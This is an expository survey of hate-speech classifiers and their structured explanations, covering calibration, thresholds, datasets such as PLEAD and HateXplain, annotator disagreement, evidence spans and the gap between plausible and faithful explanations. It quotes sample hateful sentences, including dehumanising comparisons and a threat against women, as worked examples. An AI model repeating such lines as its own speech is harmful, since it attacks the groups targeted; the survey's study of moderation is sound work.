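# Structured explanations from content classifiers: what a moderation decision should state, and whether the stated reasons are the real ones

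## From a score to an explained decision

A content classifier is a model that decides whether a piece of content breaks a given rule. Social networks run classifiers on posts and comments. Companies that offer language models run them on users' messages and the model's replies, where they are called guard models. Large platforms have too much content for people to read it all, so software does the first review and sometimes the only one.

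A platform's policy is the set of written rules it uses to judge content. Hate speech, meaning abuse that attacks people for a characteristic such as their ethnic origin, religion or gender, is among the most studied kinds of content that these policies forbid. For years, classifiers returned only a number for a suspected case. Many now also return the kind of attack, the group under attack, the offending words and a sentence or two of explanation. This extra output raises new questions about whether the reasons are good and whether they played any part in the decision.

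### What goes in and what comes out

The input is often a short text and nothing else. Perspective API, a free service that Google's subsidiary Jigsaw has run since 2017, takes a sentence or a short comment and returns scores between 0 and 1 for "toxicity" and related attributes such as threat, insult and identity attack. Hartmann, Tonneau and colleagues (2026), in *Bye Bye PERSPECTIVE API*, point out how much this leaves behind: who is speaking, to whom, and in reply to what. The service also ignores everything after the first 501 characters. (It closes on 31 December 2026, according to Jigsaw's *Sunset Announcement and Transition Period*.)

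OpenAI's moderation service accepts images as well as text. According to OpenAI's developer guide, its output has three main parts: a yes-or-no flag for the content as a whole, a yes-or-no flag for each of thirteen categories (such as hate, harassment and violence), and a score between 0 and 1 for each category.

The input to a content classifier usually doesn't include the policy. Developers train the model to reproduce the labels people have given to abusive and harmless posts, so it learns the rule only from examples. Calabrese, Ross and Lapata (2022), in *Explainable Abuse Detection as Intent Classification and Slot Filling*, objected that platforms give detailed guidelines to their human moderators but not to their models. Some newer classifiers do take the policy as input. OpenAI's *Introducing gpt-oss-safeguard* (2025) presented two open-weight models that interpret a developer's chosen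 policy when they make each decision. According to Mozilla.ai's documentation page *gpt-oss-safeguard*, the model receives the policy as its instructions, writes out some reasoning, and ends its reply with a one-word verdict, "violation" or "safe".

### From the score to an action

Before software can act on a score, somebody has to pick a threshold, the value above which it acts. Coral Project's *Toxic Comments*, a help page for the comment software Talk, describes a simple set-up built on Perspective, with a default threshold of 0.8. A commenter whose text scores above the threshold gets a warning and a chance to rewrite. If the new version is still above the threshold, the comment goes to a moderator's queue and stays off the page until the moderator accepts it.

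Large platforms more often let the software act alone. *Explainability and Hate Speech* (Calabrese, Neves and colleagues, 2024) describes the usual arrangement, in which the platform immediately removes what its system flags with high confidence, and trained people handle other suspected violations, user reports and appeals. *UniGuard* (2026) applies the same idea to guard models, which decide automatically above a threshold and otherwise pass the case to a person or a stronger model.

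Lowering the threshold catches more hate speech but also removes more harmless posts. Hu (2026) notes in *Safety-Flag*, a benchmark for moderation models, that false alarms silence users and overwhelm human reviewers, while misses defeat the purpose of moderation. Which error is worse depends on the platform and the rule, not on the score. Moving the threshold has little effect if nearly all the scores are 0 or 1, as *When Are Reasoning-Based Guardrails Not Efficient?* (2026) reports for one guard model that reasons before it answers.

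### What 0.93 leaves unsaid

Suppose a classifier gives the post "immigrants are parasites" a hate-speech score of 0.93. The post is an example from the 2022 paper by Calabrese and colleagues; the score is made up.

A score of 0.93 means a 93% probability that the post is hate speech only if the score is calibrated, which means that scores match frequencies. *Confidence scores for gated automation of large language models* (2026) gives the example that "roughly 60% of the answers scored 0.6 are correct". If a platform removes only posts with a calibrated score above 0.9, it can expect at least nine in ten removals to be correct.

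Perspective's scores do not have this property. Hartmann and colleagues report that Jigsaw normalised them against a dataset that was half toxic and half harmless, and few real comment sections have that mix. If a score of 0.93 is the correct probability on an even mix, the odds that a post is toxic are about 13 to 1. Where only one post in a hundred is toxic, the starting odds are 1 to 99 instead of 1 to 1, so the odds for a post with the same score drop to about 0.13 to 1, a probability of roughly 12%, assuming that toxic and harmless posts otherwise resemble those in the dataset. OpenAI's *Upgrading the Moderation API with our new multimodal moderation model* claims that the new model's scores do reflect likelihood. The company's developer guide adds that custom policies built on the scores may need recalibration because OpenAI plans to keep upgrading the underlying model.

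The score of 0.93 also doesn't measure how bad the post is. A crude insult of a kind common in the training data may well score higher than an elaborately worded call for violence.

Even a perfectly calibrated score would leave out most of what a person needs to agree or disagree with it, including whose rule was applied. The "hate" category in OpenAI's guide covers race, gender, ethnicity, religion, nationality, sexual orientation, disability status and caste. Immigration status is not on the list, and the guide puts hateful content about unprotected groups (chess players, in its example) under harassment. The policy text that Calabrese and colleagues use, which follows Facebook's Community Standards, does list immigration status. So the same three words could be hate speech under one policy and harassment under the other. One could reply that "immigrants" stands in for nationality or ethnicity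 here, but a score alone gives no basis for that argument.

### The same post with reasons attached

A structured explanation has fixed fields, which the system fills in for the particular post. For the running example it might look like this:

| Field | Content |
| --- | --- |
| Label | Hate speech: violates the policy (score 0.93) |
| Rule | No dehumanising comparisons aimed at people because of a protected characteristic |
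| Hate type | Dehumanising comparison |
| Target | Immigrants (protected characteristic: immigration status) |
| Evidence span | "are parasites" |
| Written sentence | The post likens immigrants to parasites, which dehumanises people because of their immigration status. |

A protected characteristic is an attribute, such as race or disability, that the policy protects. The hate type is the kind of attack, and the evidence span is the part of the post that the explanation cites as grounds for the decision. The core of the table comes from Calabrese and colleagues. They tag "immigrants" as both the target and the protected characteristic, and "are parasites" as the dehumanising comparison.

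Their contrasting case is "Artists are parasites". It has a target and a dehumanising comparison, but the policy does not protect professions, so the field for a protected characteristic stays empty and the post does not violate the rule. Anyone who disputes either decision can say which field they think is wrong.

The 2024 paper by Calabrese and colleagues compares structured explanations with two other forms to test whether the form affects how fast professional moderators work. A generic explanation is a prewritten description of the broken rule, identical for every post with the same label. For the running example, the paper's generic explanation is a passage from Meta's policy about dehumanising comparisons to insects. The passage mentions neither immigrants nor parasites. The 2022 paper does not count an extract from the policy as an explanation.

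The other form is the free-text rationale, which the model writes in ordinary sentences before or after its label. Free text can spell out an insult that a post only implies, when there may be no offending words to mark. But it may leave out the target, the kind of attack or the words that constitute it. In practice the forms mix, as in the last row of the table, which is a short piece of free text inside a structured explanation.

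### A good reason that was not the reason

Everything in the table is true of the post, but it may not be why the classifier returned 0.93. The word "immigrants" alone could have produced that score.

Calabrese and colleagues show how easily a model could learn such a shortcut. In their four training examples, "Immigrants are parasites" and "I hate immigrants" are labelled abusive, while "I love artists" and "I hate artists" are labelled non-abusive. A model that flags every post containing "immigrants" gets all four right, so the labels don't penalise it for ignoring the rest of the post. Real classifiers have had this fault. Hartmann and colleagues recount that Perspective scored "I am a gay man" as toxic in Jigsaw's own early evaluations. OpenAI's *Omni-moderation-2024-09-26 Information for developers* (2026) acknowledges that the company's models may also be biased towards certain demographic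 attributes.

Jacovi and Goldberg (2020), in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, describe an arrangement that would produce the sentence about parasites. One component makes the decision, and a second, trained on explanations that people wrote, generates the text. People who explain what is wrong with "immigrants are parasites" write about the comparison, so the second component does too, regardless of what the first based its decision on.

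The mismatch is harmless for this post because the post breaks the rule either way. But the classifier might also flag "Immigrants opened a bakery on our street", which contains the same trigger word. A moderator who has read a dozen sensible explanations about dehumanising comparisons would have had no warning of this.

Jacovi and Goldberg distinguish two properties that researchers often conflate. Plausibility is how convincing an explanation is to people, and faithfulness is how accurately it reflects how the model reached its decision. If the word "immigrants" alone raised the score, the table is plausible but unfaithful. The explanation "the word 'immigrants' raised the score" would be faithful, but it would not persuade anyone that the post had broken a rule. *Aligning Faithful Interpretations with their Social Attribution* (2020) explicitly separates the two properties in its definition,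 under which an explanation can be convincing whether or not the model was right and whether or not the explanation is faithful.

Jacovi and Goldberg suggest that a plausible but unfaithful explanation may be the worst case for decisions with consequences. Their example is a judge who reads a prediction that a defendant will reoffend and mistakes the accompanying explanation for the model's real reasoning. They also argue that people cannot judge faithfulness by reading explanations, because they would need to understand the model already, and then they would not need an explanation. If a panel of experts approves of the sentence about parasites, its approval therefore shows only that the sentence is plausible.

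Faithfulness comes in degrees. Any explanation simplifies, so Jacovi and Goldberg expect that none will be faithful without exception, and they want researchers to ask how faithful a method is on particular tasks and inputs. If the comparison contributed most of the 0.93 and "immigrants" a little, the table would be a fair account. Nobody can observe the decision process directly, so researchers rely on proxies, such as deleting the quoted words to see whether the score falls. Different proxies can disagree, and *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) still calls validating faithfulness an open problem.

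Consistency is a weaker requirement, met when an explanation agrees with its label and with the policy it cites. An explanation that names artists as the target of hate speech is inconsistent, because the policy does not protect professions. So is one that describes a dehumanising comparison under the label "no violation". Anyone can check this without access to the model's internals. *HateXScore* (Hu and Lee, 2026) automates part of the process with metrics that check, among other things, whether an explanation for a "hateful" label quotes words from the post and mentions a protected group.

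The table passes those two checks whether the score came from "are parasites" or from "immigrants", so consistency doesn't establish faithfulness. An explanation can also be faithful without being consistent with the policy. For example, a classifier might flag "Artists are parasites" as hate speech because the post insults a group, and give that as its reason. This explanation would be faithful but contradict the policy, and it would be useful because it exposes a wrong decision.

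### Who reads the explanation

How much faithfulness matters depends on which of four main readers the explanation is for. A moderator deciding whether to uphold or reverse the decision needs to see quickly which words may break which rule. The user who wrote the post needs to know what to change or contest. An auditor or regulator needs evidence that the platform applies its rules as written, and equally to everyone, across many decisions. The developer needs to know which features of the input affected the score, to fix the model where the wrong ones did.

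A merely plausible explanation can still be of some use to a moderator, because she can check it against the post. But it misleads the developer, who adds more dehumanising comparisons to the training data and doesn't fix how the classifier handles the word "immigrants". An auditor who reads only the explanations for removed posts will conclude that the platform enforces its rule against dehumanising comparisons, and will miss that the classifier flags posts for naming a group. An author who believes the explanation and rewrites the post as "immigrants are my neighbours" may find that the software removes it again.

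## Naming the rule, the hate type and the target

Most of a structured explanation consists of categories that identify the rule, the kind of attack and the target group. In *Tackling Online Abuse*, Mishra, Yannakoudakis and Shutova (2019) surveyed abuse detection, found no discussion of explanations in the field, and proposed what an explainable system should do. It should establish, with evidence, whether the writer intended abuse, to distinguish abuse from sarcasm and humour. It should point out the abusive language, whether a swear word or something less direct, such as a dehumanising comparison. It should also identify the target, whether an individual or a group.

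The rule, the hate type and the target are easy to name for "Immigrants are parasites" but harder to name for some other posts. Researchers have also used quite different fields to record this information.

### What each field can hold

*Social Bias Frames* (Sap, Gabriel and colleagues, 2019) treats intent as a separate question. Annotators read 44,671 posts from Reddit, Twitter and hate sites and recorded whether each post could offend anyone and, separately, whether its author meant it to. One post complains that the names of Korean artists are impossible to pronounce. The dataset records it as offensive to Koreans but not intended to offend, whereas a single "offensive" label would not distinguish it from deliberate abuse. However, annotators see only the text, so they have to guess the author's motive, and a model trained on their answers learns to predict those guesses.

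*Latent Hatred* (ElSherief, Ziems and colleagues, 2021) divides implicit hate, meaning hate in coded or indirect language, into six types: white grievance (which casts the majority as the real victims of racism), incitement to violence, inferiority language, irony, stereotypes and misinformation, and threats and intimidation. The researchers acknowledge that the types overlap. An ironic tweet can easily carry a stereotype, for example, but each tweet in the dataset has only one type. Naming the hate type exposes cases where a classifier rightly flags a post but misreads it, such as by taking a threat for an insult. That mistake matters if a platform handles threats more urgently than insults.

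The target can come from a closed list or from free text. *HateXplain* (Mathew, Saha and colleagues, 2020) gave annotators of 20,148 posts a list of groups under race, religion, gender and sexual orientation, plus entries such as "Refugee/Immigrant", "Others" and "None", then kept only the ten groups that appeared in at least 100 posts. Sap and colleagues let annotators write in the group, with a starter list to encourage consistency, and collected 1,414 different groups. A closed list makes it easy to compare error rates between groups but leaves out small ones. With free text, someone must decide whether "migrants" and "immigrants" are the same answer. Either way, recording the target shows when a classifier has flagged the right post but named the wrong group as the one attacked.

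The rule is the field most often missing from datasets. *Let Guidelines Guide You* (2024) points out that annotators usually consult guidelines and pick a label without recording which guideline they applied. The paper proposes that they record the guideline along with the label. Without that record, nobody can check whether a wrong label came from misreading the post or misreading the rule.

The table shows how four datasets would encode "Immigrants are parasites". Only the last row comes from a published annotation. The others come from applying each dataset's scheme to the post.

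| Dataset by | Label | Hate type | Target | Further fields |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Sap and colleagues | Offensive | No such field | "immigrants" (free text) | Intent to offend, sexual content, implied statement, whether the author belongs to the group |
| Mathew and colleagues | Hate (or offensive, or normal) | No such field | Refugee/Immigrant (closed list) | Highlighted words |
| ElSherief and colleagues | Implicit hate | Inferiority language | "immigrants" (free text) | Implied statement |
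| Calabrese and colleagues | Violates the policy | Dehumanisation | "Immigrants" (words of the post) | Protected characteristic, dehumanising comparison |

### From a policy clause to a filled form

The last row describes PLEAD, the dataset that Calabrese and colleagues published with their 2022 paper. Its fields come directly from a written policy, the Alan Turing Institute's hate speech codebook. The method comes from voice assistants. Given the command "Call John", an assistant has to recognise the request (make a call) and fill in its details, or slots (the contact is John). In PLEAD, the broken rule takes the place of the request. The paper calls this rule the "intent", a different sense from that of Mishra and colleagues, who meant the author's motive.

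Each clause of the policy has its own slots. The clause on dehumanisation has slots for a target, a protected characteristic and a dehumanising comparison, and "Immigrants are parasites" fills all three. The clauses on threats and on derogation also have slots for a target and a protected characteristic, but their third slot is for threatening speech or a derogatory opinion. The clause on support for hate crimes has slots for a hateful person, group or event and for the words that support it, but none for a target. A post claiming that Hitler was right fills both.

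Annotators fill the slots by tagging words, which produces a small parse tree with the rule at the root, the slots as branches and words from the post as leaves. A word such as "Immigrants" can fill two slots, and words that fill none are left out. Having separate slots for the target and the protected characteristic helps when the two appear in different places in the post. In one example, the target is "a breastfeeding woman", and annotators tagged the later word "she" as the protected characteristic.

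The filled slots then determine the label. A post violates the policy if it fills every slot of at least one rule, unless it also fills the "negative stance" slot. This exception covers counter speech, in which people repeat hateful remarks to reject them. "It's nonsense to say that Polish people are nasty" has a target, a protected characteristic and a derogatory opinion, but "It's nonsense" expresses a negative stance, so the post is not hateful.

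PLEAD has 3,535 English posts. According to Calabrese and colleagues (2024), 25% are dehumanising, 17% are threatening, 28% are derogatory, 5% support hate crimes, and the remaining 25% are not hateful. The posts are unusually hard to classify because people wrote them for an earlier dataset to fool a hate speech classifier, and most of the harmless ones fill all slots but one or are counter speech. Scores on PLEAD therefore don't predict how a model would do on ordinary traffic.

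Three crowdworkers tagged each post. Their tags for the protected characteristic in hateful posts overlapped by 76% to 82% on average. Tags for derogatory opinions overlapped by only 46%, partly because annotators marked different but equally valid insults in the same post. An expert reviewed half the annotations in each category and, for hateful posts, approved over 90% in every slot. This is good evidence that the tags are sound, but it doesn't show that people would independently choose the same rule, because annotators of hateful posts were told in advance which rule the post broke and whom it attacked, and only had to find the relevant words.

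### How often the fields are right

The best model in the 2022 paper builds on BART, a language model that turns one sequence of text into another. It first writes a sketch of the tree that contains the slots but no words, then reads the post again together with the sketch and fills the slots in. A fixed procedure derives the rule and the label from the finished slots. Its scores fall as the comparison becomes more specific:

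| What has to match the annotation | Score |
| --- | --- |
| Whether the post violates the policy (F1) | 74.84% |
| Which rule it violates, if any (F1) | 57.17% |
| The individual branchings of the tree (production F1) | 52.96% |
| The whole tree (exact match) | 13.88% |

F1 combines two proportions, how much of the model's output is correct and how much of the correct answer the model found. A "production" is one branching of the tree, such as the step from the target slot to the word "Immigrants". A production F1 of 52.96% therefore measures how well the individual branchings match, not the share of explanations that are entirely right. Fewer than one in seven explanations matched the annotation completely. That standard is severe, since one crowdworker's tree matched the others' in only 22% of cases on the harmless posts.

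Sap and colleagues had seen a similar drop. Their model scored 79% F1 on whether a post was offensive but 70% on whether it targeted a group, and they concluded that models at the time were poor at stating the details.

A classifier that returned only a label, RoBERTa, did better on PLEAD's yes-or-no question, with about 80% F1. But Calabrese and colleagues trained it five times from different random starting points, and versions with nearly the same F1 had learned different things. On a separate test with harmless sentences that mention a group neutrally, their scores ranged from 21% to 61%. The F1 for the label gave no hint of this. Slots at least reveal which part of a decision went wrong, although they did not make the model hard to fool. On a test that deliberately alters posts to trip up classifiers, it scored 46%, slightly below random guessing. (The researchers argue that this test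 sometimes penalises the model unfairly, because the alteration really does make a harmless post hateful.)

A moderator who saw only the label "hateful" or "not hateful" would have no reason to suspect some of the errors. One post dehumanises dark-skinned people and then claims that they obey Jews, but the model applied the dehumanising comparison to Jews. In another case it named women as the target of a remark about sexually active couples, and in a third it replaced "foxes" with "apes". The researchers attribute such inventions to the model filling gaps with stereotypes that are prominent in the training data.

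The PLEAD score dates from 2022, and BART is far smaller than today's language models, so 52.96% is not an upper limit for the task in 2026. Newer models readily name a group. Hu and Lee report a target score of 0.98 out of 1 for GPT-4o's explanations on HateXplain and 0.78 on Latent Hatred, where the hate is less explicit. These figures cannot be compared with PLEAD's, because their automatic check looks in the explanation for any group from a list, which is much easier to satisfy than putting the right words in the right slots.

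### A post that attacks several groups

The post "Immigrants are parasites and women should be shot", which joins two of PLEAD's examples, breaks two rules and has two targets. If the explanation lists the types "dehumanisation, threat" and the targets "immigrants, women", every entry is correct, but a reader of the explanation cannot tell who is being threatened. If a platform's policy doesn't protect immigrants, the threat against women may be the only ground for removal, and the stated reason is then correct only if it pairs "threat" with "women".

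HateXplain allows several targets per post but can't record which attack is aimed at which target. One of its examples insults Black women and is labelled with the targets "Women" and "African". The dataset includes a target only if at least two of the three annotators chose it, so it omits a group that only one annotator recognised, perhaps because the other two didn't know the coded term for it.

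In PLEAD a single target can have several protected characteristics, so "Black woman" is one target with two characteristics. This arguably better describes an insult aimed at Black women in particular. However, annotators tagged only one opinion per post. When a post contained several hateful opinions, as about 3% of a sample did, they chose the one that best fitted the rule and target they had been given. For posts with several targets, the researchers made a separate copy of the annotation for each target.

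As a remedy, Calabrese and colleagues suggest nested slots, with each derogatory opinion under its target. The explanation for the example above would then put "are parasites" under immigrants and "should be shot" under women. This would also make errors like the one about Jews easier to find. Counting every target when scoring explanations would be a further safeguard. Hu and Lee give full credit for naming any one clearly attacked group and concede that this can overstate performance on posts that attack several.

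### A slur that the group itself uses

Members of a group sometimes reclaim a slur and use it among themselves without hostility. The words are the same as in an attack; only the speaker and audience differ, and a classifier's input usually doesn't identify either.

Mathew and colleagues dealt with this partly by separating "offensive" from "hate" in their labels, because some words that count as slurs are everyday language in African American communities and in rap lyrics. Sap and colleagues addressed it directly by asking annotators whether a post's author seemed to belong to the group the post mentions, with "yes", "maybe" and "no" as the possible answers. Annotators agreed 94% of the time, but only about 5% of answers were "yes", and two people who each answered "yes" at random to one post in twenty would agree on about nine posts in ten. Krippendorff's alpha, which is 0 for chance agreement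 and 1 for perfect agreement, was only 0.17. Sap and colleagues' model never answered "yes" on the test set.

In PLEAD, annotators could mark a derogatory term as reclaimed, but Calabrese and colleagues left those posts out of their experiments because they were rare and the slots could not represent them. A model trained this way cannot indicate that a term is reclaimed.

Hu and Lee describe a HateXplain post that casually remarks that some people are lying already and it isn't even noon, and refers to them with a form of the N-word. The dataset labels the post non-hateful, but a language model called it hateful, quoted the word, named Black people as the target and explained the word's history. Hu and Lee think the label may be wrong, but they also allow that annotators may have read the word as in-group slang. The explanation doesn't show which is the case, because everything in it would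 be equally true of a hostile post.

A field for the speaker's relation to the group would help here, even if the classifier had to mark it "unknown". A moderator would see that the decision depends on something the classifier could not establish, and could check the speaker's profile or the rest of the conversation. If the classifier fills the field by guessing the speaker's identity from dialect, it adds a new and sensitive source of error.

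### Protected according to which list

OpenAI and Facebook are not the only companies that disagree about which groups to protect. Hu and Lee's tool contains lists of protected groups that they compiled from the rules of several platforms. The lists are their own encoding, and the platforms may have changed their policies since, but they differ in ways that would reverse decisions:

| Group | Meta | YouTube | Twitter |
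| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Immigrants | Yes | Yes | No |
| Castes, such as Dalits | Yes | Yes | No |
| Older people | No | Yes | Yes |
| Military veterans | No | Yes | No |

The Korean version of their United Nations list includes journalists and human rights defenders. Under that list, "Journalists are parasites" attacks a listed group, while under PLEAD's policy it is only rude, like the sentence about artists. So an explanation that gives the target as "immigrants" is incomplete unless it also states which policy protects them and under what heading.

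The same filled slots can also lead to different verdicts. A post that threatens artists is not hateful under PLEAD's codebook, which requires a protected characteristic, but social media platforms forbid threats and harassment against anyone. When Calabrese and colleagues prepared PLEAD for their 2024 study with professional moderators, they had to check the "not hateful" posts by hand and relabel those that directed threats or derogatory expressions at people, because the policy had changed. If the dataset had recorded only labels, they would have had no obvious place to start looking.

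### When people disagree about the answer

All these fields rely on human annotators, who often disagree. In Sap and colleagues' data, annotators named exactly the same target 80.2% of the time, and alpha was 0.50 for the target and 0.46 for intent to offend. ElSherief and colleagues found their six hate types too subtle for crowdworkers, so they hired three research assistants and trained them on seven pilot batches. The assistants' Fleiss' kappa, which has the same scale as alpha, was 0.61 on 150 tweets and 0.55 on another 150 halfway through the work. Each assistant then labelled a separate share of the tweets alone, so the recorded type for most tweets is one person's choice.

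For HateXplain, Mathew and colleagues had three annotators label each post as hate, offensive or normal, and excluded the 919 posts on which all three chose differently. The remaining labels still have problems. *Aligning Attention with Human Rationales for Self-Explaining Hate Speech Detection* (2025) describes a model whose predictions differed from the HateXplain labels on 597 of 1,922 test posts. Two researchers reviewed those 597 posts and judged 335 of the labels problematic. They didn't review the posts where the prediction matched the label, so the overall error rate is unknown, but many of the model's apparent mistakes may not have been mistakes.

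Annotators disagree more about some kinds of abuse than others. Mishra and colleagues cite a Twitter dataset on racism and sexism in which 85% of disagreements were about sexism. They suggest that sexism is hard to annotate because it is usually implicit and aimed at a whole group instead of one person.

Detailed guidelines can remove much of the disagreement. In *Two Contrasting Data Annotation Paradigms for Subjective NLP Tasks*, Röttger, Vidgen and colleagues (2021) split 60 annotators into three groups of 20 and gave every group the same 200 tweets. The group given no definition of hate speech, who were asked whether they personally found each tweet hateful, reached a kappa of 0.20. The group given a short definition did no better, at 0.15, while the group given detailed guidelines reached 0.78. The experiment covered only the choice between hateful and not hateful, so it doesn't show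 that guidelines would help as much with hate type or target. It does suggest that a one-line definition of a field does almost nothing to make people fill it in the same way.

Röttger and colleagues call the two approaches descriptive and prescriptive. Descriptive annotation records what different annotators believe, while prescriptive annotation has them all apply one stated belief. They consider neither better in general, but recommend prescriptive annotation for moderation because a company needs models that apply its policy. *On the Challenges of Building Datasets for Hate Speech Detection* (2023) gives the same advice, and Calabrese and colleagues used prescriptive annotation to build PLEAD. A platform must either remove a post or leave it up, and an author who asks which rule the post broke needs one answer.

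The opposing view is that a single answer discards information, often from the same people each time. Davani, Díaz and Prabhakaran (2021), in *Dealing with Disagreements*, note that annotators from the communities under discussion may read a post differently because of their experience, and a majority vote will usually override them. The review *The Consensus Trap* (2026) argues that the vote typically defaults to a Western, white, male perspective. Voting can also produce contradictory labels. If two posts contain the same phrase but different annotators judge each post, one majority may find it offensive and the other not, even when each annotator is consistent.

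Davani and colleagues therefore trained a model to predict each annotator's answer separately. The predictions share one representation of the text, and the spread among them serves as a measure of uncertainty. On seven tasks, one about hate speech and six about emotions, this method did as well as or better than training on the majority's answer, and the spread tracked real disagreement among annotators more closely than standard uncertainty measures did. *Beyond Majority Voting* (2026) continues in this direction by grouping annotators according to how much they agree with one another and modeling the groups' perspectives.

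The prescriptive view suits moderation better, because someone has to settle what a rule means before software can enforce it. Röttger and colleagues concede that this may ignore minority views if marginalised people have no part in writing the guidelines, but written guidelines at least let outsiders see what was chosen and object to it. Once the rule is settled, predicting where annotators would disagree helps decide which cases a person should review. A moderator should decide the case if annotators would disagree about whether the target has a protected characteristic, because the decision itself is then in doubt. If they would disagree only about whether a post is "derogation" or "dehumanisation", it breaks the policy either way and only the stated reason is uncertain.

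## Pointing to the evidence in the post

A moderator can check the rule, hate type and target fastest if she sees which words in the post they are based on. Most classifiers that supply evidence mark words in the post or quote a phrase from it. When no phrase is offensive by itself, some write a sentence stating what the post implies.

Evidence can be marked by giving each word in the post a 1 if it is part of the evidence and a 0 if it is not. If the evidence in "Immigrants are parasites" is "are parasites", the list is 0, 1, 1. An exact quotation carries the same information, and software can check that it occurs in the post, as one of HateXScore's metrics does. Neither method shows what the words are evidence of. *REMEDy* (Piano, Battistin and colleagues, 2026), a dataset of 6,011 prompts to chatbots, therefore labels each piece of evidence and allows one piece to sit inside another. In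 "Explain how to steal from a church", "steal from a church" has the label "crime act", and "church" inside it has the label "target location".

REMEDy also has a label for words that look dangerous but aren't. In "How do I kill the lights?", annotators mark "kill the lights" as a harmless span. These spans can explain why a classifier allowed something, and they also seem to improve its decisions. Piano and colleagues trained three models with and without the harmless spans and tested them on innocent prompts that sound alarming. Gemma2-9B correctly accepted 82% of these prompts when trained with the spans, but only 64% when trained without them. The gain was ten percentage points for Llama 3.2-3B and only one for Mistral-7B.

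### Collecting evidence from annotators

*X-MuTeST* (Rehman, Kasu and colleagues, 2026) collected word-by-word labels for about 17,000 posts in Hindi, Telugu and English. Three annotators read each post. If it was hateful, they gave a 1 to every word that indicated hate and a 0 to the rest. If it was harmless, they gave every word a 0. The English posts averaged about 19 words, with just under four marked as evidence.

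Having native speakers mark the evidence helped. One Hindi comment means roughly "Whoever feels offended, let them comment, dogs are allowed to bark". The speakers marked the word for dogs and the expressions for feeling offended and for barking, both of which are very offensive in Hindi. The three language models the researchers tried picked out the word for dogs but missed the other two expressions.

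In the first rounds, agreement among the annotators was 61% to 80%. Rehman and colleagues then held more guidance sessions and had them mark the posts again, which raised Fleiss' kappa to between 0.81 and 0.85. This shows that annotators can learn a common convention for marking evidence, but not how far independent readers would agree, since the sessions were meant to bring the annotators closer together.

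The annotators of HateXplain, who also highlighted words, agreed much less. *Disagreeing Rationales* (2026) gives Krippendorff's alpha as 0.42 for their labels and 0.49 for the highlighted words. The figures are 0.75 and 0.62 for HateBRXplain, a set of Brazilian Instagram comments about politicians that two experts annotated. The experts chose between two labels, offensive and inoffensive, while HateXplain's annotators chose among three, so the difference in task may explain as much of the gap as the difference in annotators.

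Annotators can highlight the same words in a post and still disagree about its label. *Majority Vote Silences Minority Values* (2026) examines HateXplain posts on which annotators were split between "hate" and "offensive". For each pair of annotators, it measures overlap as the number of words both highlighted divided by the number at least one highlighted. The average overlap was 0.586 for pairs who chose different labels and 0.568 for pairs who chose the same label, a difference easily explained by chance. Some pairs highlighted exactly the same words and still chose different labels. The paper concludes that these annotators drew the line between offensive and hateful in different places, rather than misreading the post.

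That seems right, and it means that evidence can't explain a decision by itself. A moderator who sees a highlighted slur knows which word the classifier picked out, but she still needs the rule to decide whether the slur amounts to hate speech. And if people who agree on the label share little more than half of their highlighted words (an overlap of 0.568), there is no single correct set of words to compare a model with.

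Researchers still need one set of highlighted words per post for training and testing. In *Learning from Sufficient Rationales*, Kamp, Beinborn and Fokkens (2025) made two versions of HateXplain, one with every word that any annotator highlighted and one with only the words that all of them highlighted. Suppose one annotator highlights all of "Immigrants are parasites" and two highlight only "parasites". The evidence is the whole post in the first version and only "parasites" in the second, so a model that highlights "are parasites" matches neither.

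Language models now do some of the work of marking evidence. Annotators marked the first 1,000 REMEDy prompts by hand, and then a language model drafted the evidence. Software removed phrases that didn't occur in the prompt, and people corrected wrong labels and removed unnecessary spans. This is cheaper than marking everything by hand, but reviewers are better at catching wrong evidence than at noticing phrases the model missed.

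### The right label with the wrong words

A conventional classifier returns only a score, so a second method has to identify which words in the post affected it. A common choice is LIME, which removes different combinations of words and uses the changes in the score to estimate how much each word contributed. A language model can list the words when asked. The usual measure for either list is token F1, computed word by word against the annotators' marks.

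According to Rehman and colleagues, Mathew and colleagues warned when they published HateXplain that a model may classify posts accurately while its reasoning does not match that of people. Newer results for Hindi illustrate this. A classifier built on the multilingual model XLM-R classified 85% of the posts correctly, but the words LIME extracted from it matched the words people would point to with a token F1 of only 0.31. Llama 3.1 had a higher token F1 of 0.43 but classified only 52% of the posts correctly, which is worse than calling every post harmless, since about two thirds of them were. Classification accuracy therefore can't substitute for a measure of how well a model's reasons match people's, or the reverse.

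The extraction method also makes a difference. Rehman and colleagues developed one that compares the model's output on the full post with its output on single words, pairs and triples. It raised the token F1 from 0.31 to 0.39 on the same XLM-R classifier, without changing any of the classifier's decisions. Poor evidence may therefore result from a poor extraction method rather than from a classifier that relies on the wrong parts of the post.

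Piano and colleagues found a similar gap between labels and evidence for chatbot prompts. They counted a phrase as found if the words it shared with an annotated phrase made up at least half of the words that appeared in either one. GPT-4o-mini had an F1 of 0.90 for separating safe from unsafe prompts, 0.63 for finding the evidence, and 0.41 for both finding the evidence and labeling it correctly. After training on REMEDy, the much smaller Gemma2-9B scored 0.98, 0.84 and 0.77 on the same measures.

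Part of the gap comes from annotation conventions, such as whether to mark "steal" or "steal from a church", which a model can't infer without seeing the annotations. On HateXplain, where the marked phrases tend to be short, GPT-4o-mini found 61% of them under the half-overlap standard and 91% when Piano and colleagues lowered the required overlap to a tenth. They take this to suggest that models find the right evidence but mark too much text around it. But the lower standard is very lenient. Kamp and colleagues found that the evidence makes up 19% of an average HateXplain post, so where it forms a single phrase, a model could pass by quoting the whole post.

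*TRACE* (Wu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) tested 18 guard models on prompts, on the reasoning that language models wrote in response, and on the final replies. Locating the evidence matters more in such reasoning than in a three-word post, because the reasoning can run to thousands of words with one dangerous passage in the middle. Three large language models labelled each text and quoted evidence for their labels. Wu and colleagues kept a quotation only if it appeared word for word in the text and came from a model that had voted with the majority. Where no quotation qualified, people took over.

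Of the model families, only Octopus, YuFeng-XGuard and OpenAI's gpt-oss-safeguard give explanations. The largest model in each of these families had an F1 between 80% and 88% for its labels, but its evidence overlapped with the reference quotations by only 10% to 15%. In one case in the paper, Octopus correctly labelled a prompt, the reasoning and the reply as unsafe, but its explanations did not identify the unsafe passage in any of them.

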